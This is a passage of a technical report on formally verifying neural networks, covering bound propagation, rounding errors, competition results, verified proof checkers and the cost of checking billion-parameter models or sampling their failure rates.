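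A certificate from such a run would contain:

- the region and the property to be proved;
- a lower and an upper bound for the input of every ReLU;
- a slope α for each ReLU that can switch;
- the tree of case splits, with a β for each split.

A checker recomputes the linear bounds from these numbers. It has to confirm that every α lies between 0 and 1, that no β is negative and that the cases cover the whole region. Nobody has to trust the optimiser, because badly chosen slopes make the bounds weaker but not false.

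### From one layer to the whole network

The soundness proof can follow the layers. Let B₀ be the region of inputs and Bₖ a box of ranges for the values after layer k. For interval bounds, the kernel checks one lemma per layer:

```
lemma k:   for every a in Bₖ₋₁, layerₖ(a) lies in Bₖ
theorem:   for every x in B₀, net(x) lies in the last box
```

The theorem follows by chaining the lemmas, as it did for a single forward pass, but each lemma now covers infinitely many vectors. A general theorem about linear layers, proved once, reduces each lemma to a finite computation with the weights. An untrusted program can supply the boxes, rounded outwards to a few digits, as outside solvers do for TorchLean.

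For CROWN, the lemma relates two linear functions instead of two boxes. It states that cₖ·layerₖ(a) + dₖ ≤ cₖ₋₁·a + dₖ₋₁ for every a in Bₖ₋₁. Chaining these inequalities from the output back to the input bounds the network by a linear function of x.

### Including the rounding

These lemmas are about real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, which can matter. George and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Jia and Rinard used numerical error to refute claims of robustness.

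A small addition to each lemma covers the rounding. A 32-bit operation that rounds to the nearest number changes its result by at most a factor of 1 ± 2⁻²⁴. In a weighted sum of m inputs and a bias, every term goes through at most m + 1 such operations, so the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most about

(m + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|bᵢ| + Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ xⱼ|)

Widening each range by this amount gives a box that also contains the floating-point results. In the two-unit network, the absolute values of the first hidden unit's terms add up to at most 1 + 8 + 2 = 11, so its range grows by 3 · 2⁻²⁴ · 11, or about 0.000002. Carrying the widened ranges to the output raises the bound from 26 to about 26.00002.

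The lemma now holds for every floating-point vector in Bₖ₋₁, and the chain works as before. Because the error bound does not depend on the order of the additions, the theorem covers a server that adds the same products in a different order each time. The theorem requires each operation to round according to the IEEE 754 standard. The proof can use the ranges to establish that no value becomes too large for the number format.

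For 16-bit models, the extra width is a serious problem. Bfloat16 keeps 8 significant bits, so storing a value can change it by up to 1/256 of its size. Verifiers of image classifiers often work with regions in which each pixel may change by 1/255 of its full range. A proof about a bfloat16 model would have to account for a change of roughly that relative size after every layer.

### What one region costs

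Computing interval bounds takes two multiply-adds per weight, one for each end of the range, which is twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. For the MNIST network with 668,672 weights, Lean's kernel would take 13 to 28 seconds if it did each integer multiply-add separately.

CROWN is much more expensive because it needs bounds for the hidden units before it can bound the output. Each of these takes its own pass back to the input:

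```
first hidden layer:          2 × 784 × 512                =   0.8 million
second hidden layer:         2 × 512 × (784 × 512)        = 411.0 million
nine score differences:      9 × (512 × 512 + 784 × 512)  =   6.0 million
total multiply-adds:                                      ≈ 418 million
```

The last line covers the proof that the predicted digit's score stays above the other nine. The total is 625 times the computation of a forward pass, and the kernel would need 1.2 to 2.4 hours without packing. Packing greatly reduces this time because most of the work is multiplying one matrix by another. About 524,000 long multiplications replace the 411 million short ones and take 3 to 5 seconds. Unpacking the 803,000 resulting coefficients and applying them to the input ranges takes another 8 to 15 seconds.

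Case splits multiply the running time again. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the library behind α,β-CROWN evaluates up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one batch on a GPU. Even if the kernel reuses the bounds for the hidden units, each case of the MNIST problem needs at least one pass back through the network for one score difference, which takes 7 to 14 seconds without packing. At that rate, a proof with 100,000 cases would take 8 to 16 days.

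In the one-billion-parameter transformer, the weight matrices of the 15 layers produce about 325,000 values per token. Each value needs an upper and a lower bound, and each bound takes a pass back through half the layers on average, for a total of about 220 trillion multiply-adds. Lean's kernel would take about 100 years to do these at 15 µs each, or 5 to 7.5 days if packed columns cut the time to 2 to 3 ns each. This estimate leaves out attention between tokens, and the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything.

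### Why the bounds widen

Interval bounds don't track how values depend on each other, and each layer adds to the error. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. After 20 layers like the first, the computed ranges would be 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

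Wide layers make this worse. In a linear layer with 1,664 inputs and random weights, scaled so that an ordinary input vector keeps its size, the absolute weights of each unit add up to about 33. Each range therefore becomes about 33 times as wide. After two such layers, a range of ±0.001 has grown to more than ±1.

To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's bounds for hidden units with interval bounds. On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds did not change. With four layers they changed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792.

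Attention is harder to bound than a linear layer because an attention score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input, a query computed from the current token and a key computed from another token. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard if each coordinate of each token can vary within an interval, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if the tokens vary only over a given list of substitutions, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. The difficulty therefore comes from the product of query and key rather than from softmax, which is often assumed to be the cause.

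Softmax does lead to loose bounds if a verifier doesn't use the fact that the outputs add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights. The first lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the second could be as large as the first. But the three lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

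Methods that bound one operation at a time assume the worst case for each, even if the worst cases cannot occur together. Ataei's alternative bounds the whole head at once. Halving the region's size cuts the error of this bound to about a quarter, but only halves the error of interval bounds. On every head of GPT-2 small, the new bound was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei tested the heads individually, so these results do not include errors that build up over several layers. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) stay closer to α-CROWN in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, giving the bounds for a transformer's operations adjustable parameters.

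### Exact answers are NP-complete

Case splitting can always settle a question about a ReLU network, since a network with every ReLU fixed is linear. But k undecided units can produce 2ᵏ cases. Deciding whether some input in a region violates a property is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so an efficient method for all such questions would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. To solve the puzzle, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(z − x − y) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 otherwise. The sum of these units over all clauses is 0 exactly when the puzzle is solved. Two more units for each variable check that it is 0 or 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at those two values and positive in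 between. A verifier that can determine whether any input makes both the clause sum and all the variable checks 0 can therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness does not prove that exact verification takes exponential time, and many individual problems are easy in practice. The VNN-COMP benchmarks include 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

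### The largest networks certified so far

α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its results show that the number of weights says little about how hard a network is to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Region | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
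| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | Between one pixel and all 150,528 colour values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Lattice networks, two inputs | 17,000–67 million | All inputs between −2 and 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Around one image | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | ±1/255 for every colour value | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Box around variations of a sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
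| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | All states, 2 to 6 dimensions | 12 | 6 | 6 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its cases change only one pixel. The transformers are very small, and the benchmark's designers made them easier to verify by replacing layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with a fixed rescaling. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not decide 77 of the 200 transformer cases within the 100-second limit.

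Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this result is doubtful because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, since its designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, proved 111 cases. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. How it was built would matter less if the competition required certificates that others can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

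Larger perturbations quickly reduce the success rate, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of all test images stay correct under changes of up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of 8/255, these figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each image. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best network classified 41.9% of the images correctly, and 28.4% of all images were provably correct at 1/255.

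Most of these results are theorems about real arithmetic, not about the running program. The organisers run each counterexample in a fixed version of a standard inference program and do not penalise a counterexample whose output misses the requirement by less than 0.0001. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Only two rows of the table, the lattice networks and the safety certificates, concern every input the network is meant to receive. These networks take at most six numbers as input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and covering all possible images with boxes of ±1/255 would take about 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ boxes. Dividing the inputs into small regions therefore fails for the same reason as trying every prompt.

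A transformer language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and verifiers usually let these numbers vary within a small radius. Zhang and colleagues mainly certify that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, only their method, of those they tested, could certify this in more than 40% of cases. They also verified GPT-2 small from end to end, which they believe nobody had reported before. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

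These certificates are strict proofs only for the first layer. In later layers, part of the error bound comes from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues proved on each of 60 prompts that one attention head of GPT-2 small keeps attending most to the same token at a radius of 0.0005. For another head, which earlier research had assigned the same role, they could prove this on only one prompt. Ladner and colleagues cite another method, ZonoGPT, for verifying large GPT models, so GPT-2 medium may not be the size limit.

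The bigger weakness is that the radius is so small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, so for real text, a certificate proves no more than a single forward pass does. A region wide enough to contain every token would cover all prompts of a given length, but its bounds would almost certainly be useless after a few layers.

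For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the designers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and drew a box around all their embeddings. The verifier then proves that a small network classifies everything in the box correctly. The theorem covers untried variations as long as their embeddings fall inside the box. It doesn't cover the much larger network that computes the embeddings.

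### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of what the network does. A proof that uses such an explanation can be much shorter, as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* demonstrates for transformers that find the largest of several numbers. In the main experiment, the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the 151 trained models are right on 99.92% of them.

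A lower bound on this accuracy is a theorem about every possible input, but it allows the model to be wrong on some of them. Gross and co-authors first worked out how the models find the answer. The attention head weights a number about 3.4 times as heavily as the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

The 102 proof strategies use this explanation to different degrees. Running the model on every input uses none of it. The cubic strategy uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on other lists made up of the same numbers. This reduces the number of cases to check from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. The remaining 100 strategies avoid checking even that many cases by bounding parts of the model separately. For example, they replace the matrix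 that determines the attention scores with a much simpler one that depends only on the size of the number.

| Strategy | Proved accuracy, average | Operations | Time in Lean's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 33 years |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 4 minutes |
| Best of the shorter ones | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 16 seconds |
| The same without one refinement | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 16 seconds |

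(The times are estimates for integer weights, with two operations per multiply-add and 15 µs for each multiply-add.)

The cubic strategy weakens the bound by less than five percentage points and makes the proof about four million times shorter. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 weakens the bound by 25 points. The refinement in the last two rows applies to sums of two terms that depend on the same number. Bounding each term separately lets that number take different values in the two terms. The refinement moves the average of one term into the other before bounding them, which reduces the error and barely lengthens the proof. Among the shorter proofs, those for models that fit the simplified explanation more closely tend to give better bounds.

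The main obstacle is that error bounds grow when they are combined, much as intervals widen. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has a small error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the proved accuracy worthless. In the trained model, these errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but Gross and co-authors found no short explanation for this and suspect that often none exists. If they are right, a short proof about a deep network may be impossible even for people who understand its main mechanisms well, because the proof must still account for everything that understanding leaves out.

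A follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), applies the method to networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. A better explanation of these networks led to shorter proofs with tighter bounds than earlier explanations did.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) moves on to language models and tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. Its main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. Some tests of the training method also cover larger models, including one with 124 million parameters. The proof relies on a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in all layers of a model with one shared list of features. If the description is off by at most εₗ₋₁ before a layer, and the layer can stretch differences by at most a factor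 Kₗ, then the error after the layer is at most

εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where δₗ is the new error that the description makes at this layer. The new error stays small only if the features hardly influence each other. But even a small one grows quickly: with K = 2 and δ = 0.01 in every layer, the bound reaches 328 after 15 layers.

Training the crosscoder with a penalty on all but the strongest feature at each unit reduces the new error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature strength at a unit. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% when the crosscoder was allowed to describe the activations 20% less accurately. With these improvements, the method gives meaningful bounds for a single feed-forward layer of the 33-million-parameter model, but not for the whole model.

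## What is gained by moving the checking to a verified external program?

In Tomar's proof, compiled checks ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the kernel, but turning their results into theorems required extra axioms. The risk of such an axiom depends on the software that turns a definition into a running program. A verified compiler removes most of that software from the trusted computing base.

### From a definition to a running program

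The starting point is the same as for proof by computation: a checking function f and its soundness theorem. Instead of asking the kernel to evaluate f, the programmer takes four further steps:

1. Translate f into an ordinary programming language.
2. Compile the translation into machine code.
3. Run the machine code on a file that contains the network, the claim and a certificate.
4. Bring the answer back into the proof assistant.

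The theorem about f covers none of these steps. If the compiler has a bug, the machine code may accept a claim that f would reject.

CakeML is a functional programming language that solves this problem for translation and compilation. Its translator turns a function defined in the proof assistant HOL4 into a CakeML program and proves that the two behave the same. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes using it on a checker of rounding errors. The translator generates conditions that exclude run-time failures such as division by zero, and the developers had to prove that their fractions work with CakeML's test for equality. Compiling the checker took about 90 minutes, but it only has to be done once.

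CakeML's compiler then produces machine code for one of six processor architectures, with a proof that the code behaves like the source program. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) contrasts this with the fragile alternative of using an ordinary compiler and validating its output separately for every program.

The usual reason for moving the checking to a verified external program is speed. *Dandelion* (2022) certifies approximations of elementary functions, which an integer-only network needs for its exponentials. HOL4 computes with exact fractions, and these grew so large that a single multiplication could take six hours. *Dandelion* therefore moved these computations into a program verified with CakeML.

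### What remains to be trusted

| Component | Checker extracted from Rocq, compiled with OCaml | Checker verified with CakeML |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant's kernel | Trusted | Trusted |
| Translator and compiler | Trusted | Proved correct |
| Memory management and large integers | Trusted | Proved correct |
| Code that interprets the input file | Trusted unless proved separately | Trusted unless proved separately |
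| Operating system and interface to it | Trusted | Trusted |
| Processor | Trusted | Trusted to match a formal model of its instructions |

Dandelion's checker is verified, but the code that reads its input is not, so an error in that code could make a correct checker check the wrong claim. For a neural network, a program that reads the bytes of each weight in the wrong order would produce a valid result about a different network.

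The checker cake_lpr, which verifies the output of logic solvers, shows how a proof can include this step. Its correctness theorem is about the binary program. If the program prints its success message, then the file named on the command line contains a formula that no assignment of true and false satisfies. The developers also proved that printing a formula and reading it back returns it unchanged. The program may run out of memory, but then it gives no verdict instead of a wrong one.

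### The largest SAT proofs

SAT solvers look for solutions to formulas like those in 3-SAT. When a formula has none, a solver can output a certificate, a list of new clauses that each follow from earlier ones and end in a contradiction. For example, no assignment satisfies these four clauses:

```
1:  a or b              2:  not-a or b
3:  a or not-b          4:  not-a or not-b

5:  b                   (from 1 and 2)
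6:  contradiction       (from 5, 3 and 4)
```

If b were false, a would have to be true by clause 1 and false by clause 2, so b must be true. But then a has to be true by clause 3 and false by clause 4. Each line of the certificate lists the clauses it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) present cake_lpr in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* and report that its strong guarantees slow it down only a little. Many solvers leave references to earlier clauses out of their proofs. In *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, Tan, Heule and Myreen add these references with separate, unverified tools. A mistake in these tools can make a check fail, but it can't make cake_lpr accept a false result.

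SAT solvers have settled several mathematical problems with enormous certificates:

- Pythagorean triples: however one colours the numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours, three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c².
- Schur number five: however one colours the numbers from 1 to 161 with five colours, some a, b and a + b have the same colour (a and b may be equal).
- Empty hexagon: among any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside.

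| Result | Proof size | Processor time | Checked by a verified program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples (2016) | About 200 TB | About 35,000 hours to solve | Yes, in 2017, by a checker extracted from Coq |
| Schur number five (2017) | About 2,000 TB | About 36 years to check | Yes, by a checker proved correct in the prover ACL2 |
| Empty hexagon (2024) | About 180 TB | About 26,000 hours to solve and check | Yes, by cake_lpr |

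The first check of the Pythagorean proof used an unverified C program.

Processor time provides a way to compare these proofs with a network. TorchLean's compiled digits checker takes 50 ns per weight, and the one-billion-parameter model needs 881 million multiply-adds for a token:

```
empty hexagon:            26,000 hours        ≈ 94 million seconds
multiply-adds at 50 ns:   94 million ÷ 50 ns  ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵
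tokens:                   1.9 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 881 million ≈ 2.1 million
```

With FloatLib's emulated floats, the same processor time would be enough for about 380,000 tokens. The 180 TB of proof is as much data as a program would read by going through the model's 1 GB of 8-bit weights 180,000 times, so the amount of data in a billion-parameter model is no obstacle for a verified program.

Size alone does not rule out the kernel either. Tomar's proof took about 530,000 hours in Lean's kernel, more than the 36 years (about 315,000 hours) for Schur number five. At the middle estimate of 3.7 hours per token, 530,000 hours would be enough for about 143,000 tokens.

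All three SAT computations consisted of many subproblems, more than 300,000 for the hexagon. Tan and colleagues have a proof format that lets several machines check the pieces in parallel, followed by a check that the pieces fit together. This is the same idea as dividing a forward pass into lemmas. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a checker that processes a certificate while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store hundreds of terabytes. This checker is proved correct down to its code for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, but LLVM's translation of that code into machine code must still be trusted.

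### Verified checkers for neural networks

Checkers for neural networks are much less mature. The best documented one checks proofs from Marabou, a program that verifies ReLU networks by splitting cases and solving linear equations and inequalities. To rule out a case, Marabou supplies multipliers that combine the equations into an impossible one. For instance, if y = 2f₂ − f₁, f₂ is at most 1 and f₁ is at least 0, then y is at most 2, so it can't be 4. The checker only has to multiply and add, without any search.

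Marabou's original checker is an unverified C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, an industrial prover whose functions can also run as OCaml programs. The new checker uses exact fractions. They tested it on five proofs about ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each:

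| Checker | Time for one proof |
|---|---|
| C++, full check | 2.6–15 s |
| Imandra, lists, full check | 5–37 min |
| Imandra, search trees, full check | 27 min to 3.4 h |
| Imandra, search trees, without checking lemmas | 11–50 s |

The lemmas are intermediate bounds that Marabou derived, and checking them takes up most of the checker's running time. If the Imandra version skips them, it is only about twice as slow as the C++ version on most of the proofs, but its result then depends on Marabou having derived these bounds correctly. Storing vectors as lists made the checker easier to verify than storing them as search trees.

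Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, verified the central part of a later version, Imarabou. Their theorems cover the multipliers, the completeness of each case split and all eight kinds of lemma. The final theorem, that the property holds whenever the whole program accepts, is still missing. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, Imarabou averaged 106 seconds and the C++ checker 0.05 seconds.

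Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of Imarabou's roughly 2,100-fold slowdown to data structures that they chose to make the proofs easier, and exact fractions account for some of the rest. Verification itself is not the cause, since cake_lpr loses little speed to it and FloatLib's additions are only about four times slower than MPFR's. A faster verified checker therefore seems possible, but somebody would have to redo the proofs for more complicated data structures.

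Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoid most of the work for individual inputs. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to compute one number L for each pair of classes. L limits how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input changes. Without biases, it is a product over the layers:

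L = ‖last-layer row j − last-layer row i‖ · ‖M₁‖ · ‖M₂‖ · … · ‖Mₙ₋₁‖

Here ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix M can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so it doesn't appear in the product. If L is 8 and the input can move by at most 0.3, the difference between the two classes' scores can change by at most 2.4, so a class that leads by 3 stays ahead.

Once the program has computed L for every pair, it takes about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of the network's size. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, it certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. An earlier, unverified certifier reached 95.76% on the same network.

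That earlier certifier had serious flaws. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but an attack succeeded on 8,682 of those images. A second bug made it certify any output whose scores were all equal. Its method was also unsound in principle, because it approximates the stretch factors from below. Tobler and colleagues instead approach them from above by repeatedly replacing M with MᵀM, scaling and rounding the result, and adding a bound for the rounding error.

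The one-off preparation reveals how fast this kind of code runs. For images with 784 pixels, nearly all the work is multiplying 784 × 784 matrices:

```
one product, half of it by symmetry:   784³ ÷ 2    ≈ 0.24 billion
12 rounds, with the smaller layers:                ≈ 3 billion multiply-adds
reported time:                         20 minutes  = 1,200 s
time per multiply-add:                 1,200 s ÷ 3 billion ≈ 0.4 µs
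```

The same calculation for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values, gives about 20 hours, which fits the report that this network took hours.

The Dafny proof has gaps of its own. It assumes several facts about matrices as axioms, and it covers exact arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point. Dafny's verifier and compiler are also part of the trusted computing base. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) addresses both, so future certifiers may have to trust less.

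The method does not extend to a transformer. Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys, so no single number limits how fast the output can change over all inputs. Even for a network with only linear layers and ReLU, the product of the stretch factors grows quickly with depth.

### What a billion-parameter model would cost

A verified external program could run the forward pass itself. The table shows the price of doing this for the one-billion-parameter model, at the same rates as before and with 8 GB of memory for the external programs. No project has verified a complete program of this kind, so the speeds are based on arithmetic in existing compiled code.

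| Program | Time per multiply-add | One token | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, separate integers | 10–21 µs | 2.4–5.1 h | 99–208 days, $400–2,400 |
| Lean's kernel, packed integers | – | 14–24 s | 2.8–4.9 h, $0.19–0.33 |
| Compiled exact fractions, as in the Dafny certifier | 0.4 µs | 6 min | 4 days, $9 |
| Compiled emulated floats, FloatLib | 0.28 µs | 4 min | 2.7 days, $6 |
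| Compiled built-in floats, as in TorchLean | 0.05 µs | 44 s | 12 h, $1 |
| Unverified GPU code | – | 0.3 ms | 0.3 s |

(The GPU figures assume that the time goes into reading 1 GB of weights at 3 TB per second for each token.)

For an integer model, moving the checking to an external program gains nothing over packed columns in the kernel unless the programmer also optimises the program. With machine integers and an assumed 3 ns per multiply-add, a token would take under 3 seconds. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* describes a language suited to such code. Pancake reuses the lower part of CakeML's verified compiler, but it is a lower-level language than CakeML and lacks its automatic memory management, which can pause a program to free memory.

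Floating-point models benefit far more. The kernel takes 70 to 350 µs to emulate one multiply-add, so FloatLib's compiled code is 250 to 1,250 times faster. Programs that consist mostly of operations the kernel is slow at, such as the hashing in Sable's verifier, gain about as much.

The compiled programs in the table still take between 130,000 and a million times as long as a GPU. Most of this gap comes from the hardware, since a GPU does thousands of operations at once and the figures for the other programs assume a single processor core. A thousand cores would cut the time for an answer from 12 hours to about 43 seconds. A verified compiler for GPU code would cut it further, but would need a formal model of how the GPU executes operations in parallel.

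### Bringing the answer back

The simplest way to use a claim that the external program has accepted is to add it as an axiom. The Lean proof of the empty-hexagon theorem does this. Lean's kernel checked that the geometric statement follows if one particular formula has no solution, and the proof assumes as an axiom that it has none. The reason to believe the axiom is that the external program, cake_lpr, accepted the claim. But cake_lpr's correctness proof is in HOL4, and nobody has transferred it to Lean. A reader therefore has to trust both systems and check that the formula in the axiom matches the file that cake_lpr read.

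For a model, the axiom would have to identify the weights, for example by a fingerprint. The kernel can accept such an axiom in almost no time. The external program should also compute the fingerprint, because the kernel would take 10 to 17 hours to hash 1 GB of weights. It could run more than a thousand forward passes with packed columns in that time.

Alternatively, the external program can find a smaller check that the kernel can repeat. For example, a program that proves a bound may try thousands of case splits and pass on only those the proof needs. This requires no extra axiom, but the kernel must be able to evaluate the checker. Carneiro (2023) warns in *Lean4Lean*, which discusses a new Lean kernel, that reduction often gets stuck on functions that exist only as compiled code.

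There is less room for this in a forward pass, because the kernel would have to repeat nearly all of it. For integer models it's better to skip the external program, while for floating-point models an axiom is likely to be the only practical option.

### What a second checker adds

A second program that checks the same proof can catch errors in the first program. Lean has an unusually large choice of checkers, with 36 listed in Lean Kernel Arena, including ones written in COBOL and TeX. The official kernel accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs in the test suite, but nine of the listed checkers accept at least one, and the worst accepts six.

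The test results show that the checkers do not make mistakes independently. If they did, two of them would rarely accept the same false proof, but six of the nine faulty checkers accept the same invalid proof, "rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested". Some of the six are related programs, such as nanoclo and its Fortran version, but others are not obviously related. nanoclo, written in Rust, accepts two invalid proofs, and lazylean, written in C++, accepts those two and one more. If their errors were independent, they would share 2 × 3 ÷ 97 = 0.06 mistakes on average.

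The likely explanation is that some rules of Lean's logic are easy to get wrong in the same way. Developers also copy from each other. Carneiro's lean4lean, for example, began as a direct port of the official kernel from C++ to Lean, so it could have inherited errors in that kernel's design. The port guards better against errors in the C++ code or its compiler.

Agreement between checkers is therefore good evidence against accidental bugs in one program and weaker evidence against a shared misunderstanding. It doesn't protect against a badly stated theorem or a file with the wrong weights, because every checker receives the same input. Checkers can also disagree without either being wrong. The suite has 30 tests on which a checker may answer either way, and the official kernel and nano-lean disagree on several of them.

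Heavy computations also reduce the number of checkers that can usefully re-check a proof. Only 26 of the 36 checkers complete the GF(3) matrix product, and six of those accept some invalid proof. That leaves 20 candidates for a network proof, several of which are versions of the same program.

Carneiro hopes to go further and prove a kernel correct. This requires two theorems: that the program accepts only what Lean's logic allows, and that the logic itself can't prove False. Carneiro worries more about the first, because a large program can easily contain trivial errors. Gödel's incompleteness theorem seems to rule out such a proof within Lean, but lean4lean stops reducing after a fixed number of steps, so the proof doesn't have to show that reduction always ends. According to Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean takes 20% longer than the official kernel on mathlib and 3% longer on the matrix product.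 It accepts none of the invalid proofs but rejects seven valid ones.

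## How much can random sampling establish?

Bound propagation can't cover every prompt that a large language model may receive, however fast the checker is. Running the model on a random sample of prompts can at least put an upper bound on how often it fails. Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to check a single run, if the checker recomputes only some of the model's layers.

### Bounding a failure rate

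Let p be the fraction of inputs on which a model fails. A random input causes no failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs cause none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). To bring this down to δ, a tester needs

n = ln(1/δ) / p

tests without a failure. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 tests, one in a million takes 3 million, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. If one of the n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

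For the one-billion-parameter model on one processor core, the earlier prices give these totals:

| What runs for each test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, Lean's kernel, packed integers | 12–20 h, about $1 | 1.3–2.3 years, $800–1,400 | 1,300–2,300 years, $0.8–1.4 million |
| One pass, Lean's kernel, separate integers | 1.3 years, $3,000 | 1,300 years, $3 million | 1.3 million years, $3 billion |
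| One pass, verified external program, built-in floats | 37 h, $3 | 4.2 years, $3,300 | 4,200 years, $3.3 million |
| 1,000-token answer, Lean's kernel, packed integers | 1–1.7 years, $570–990 | 960–1,700 years, $570,000–990,000 | 1–1.7 million years, $570–990 million |

Each test in the first three rows covers a single token and takes the stored information about earlier tokens as given. Many failures appear only in a whole answer, so the last row, which covers whole answers, is more realistic. The tests are independent, so 1,000 cores could test 3,000 answers in 8 to 15 hours.

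A popular service needs a very low failure rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean over 2,500 failures a day.

For an average score, such as the share of questions that a model answers correctly, Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the average over n random inputs is off by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²), so

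n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Keeping the error to at most one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests. At one pass per test, Lean's kernel would need three to five days with packed columns. For rare failures, the formula behind this figure gives far more tests than necessary. With a maximum error of one in a million, it gives 1.8 trillion tests instead of 3 million.

### What the kernel can't check about a sample

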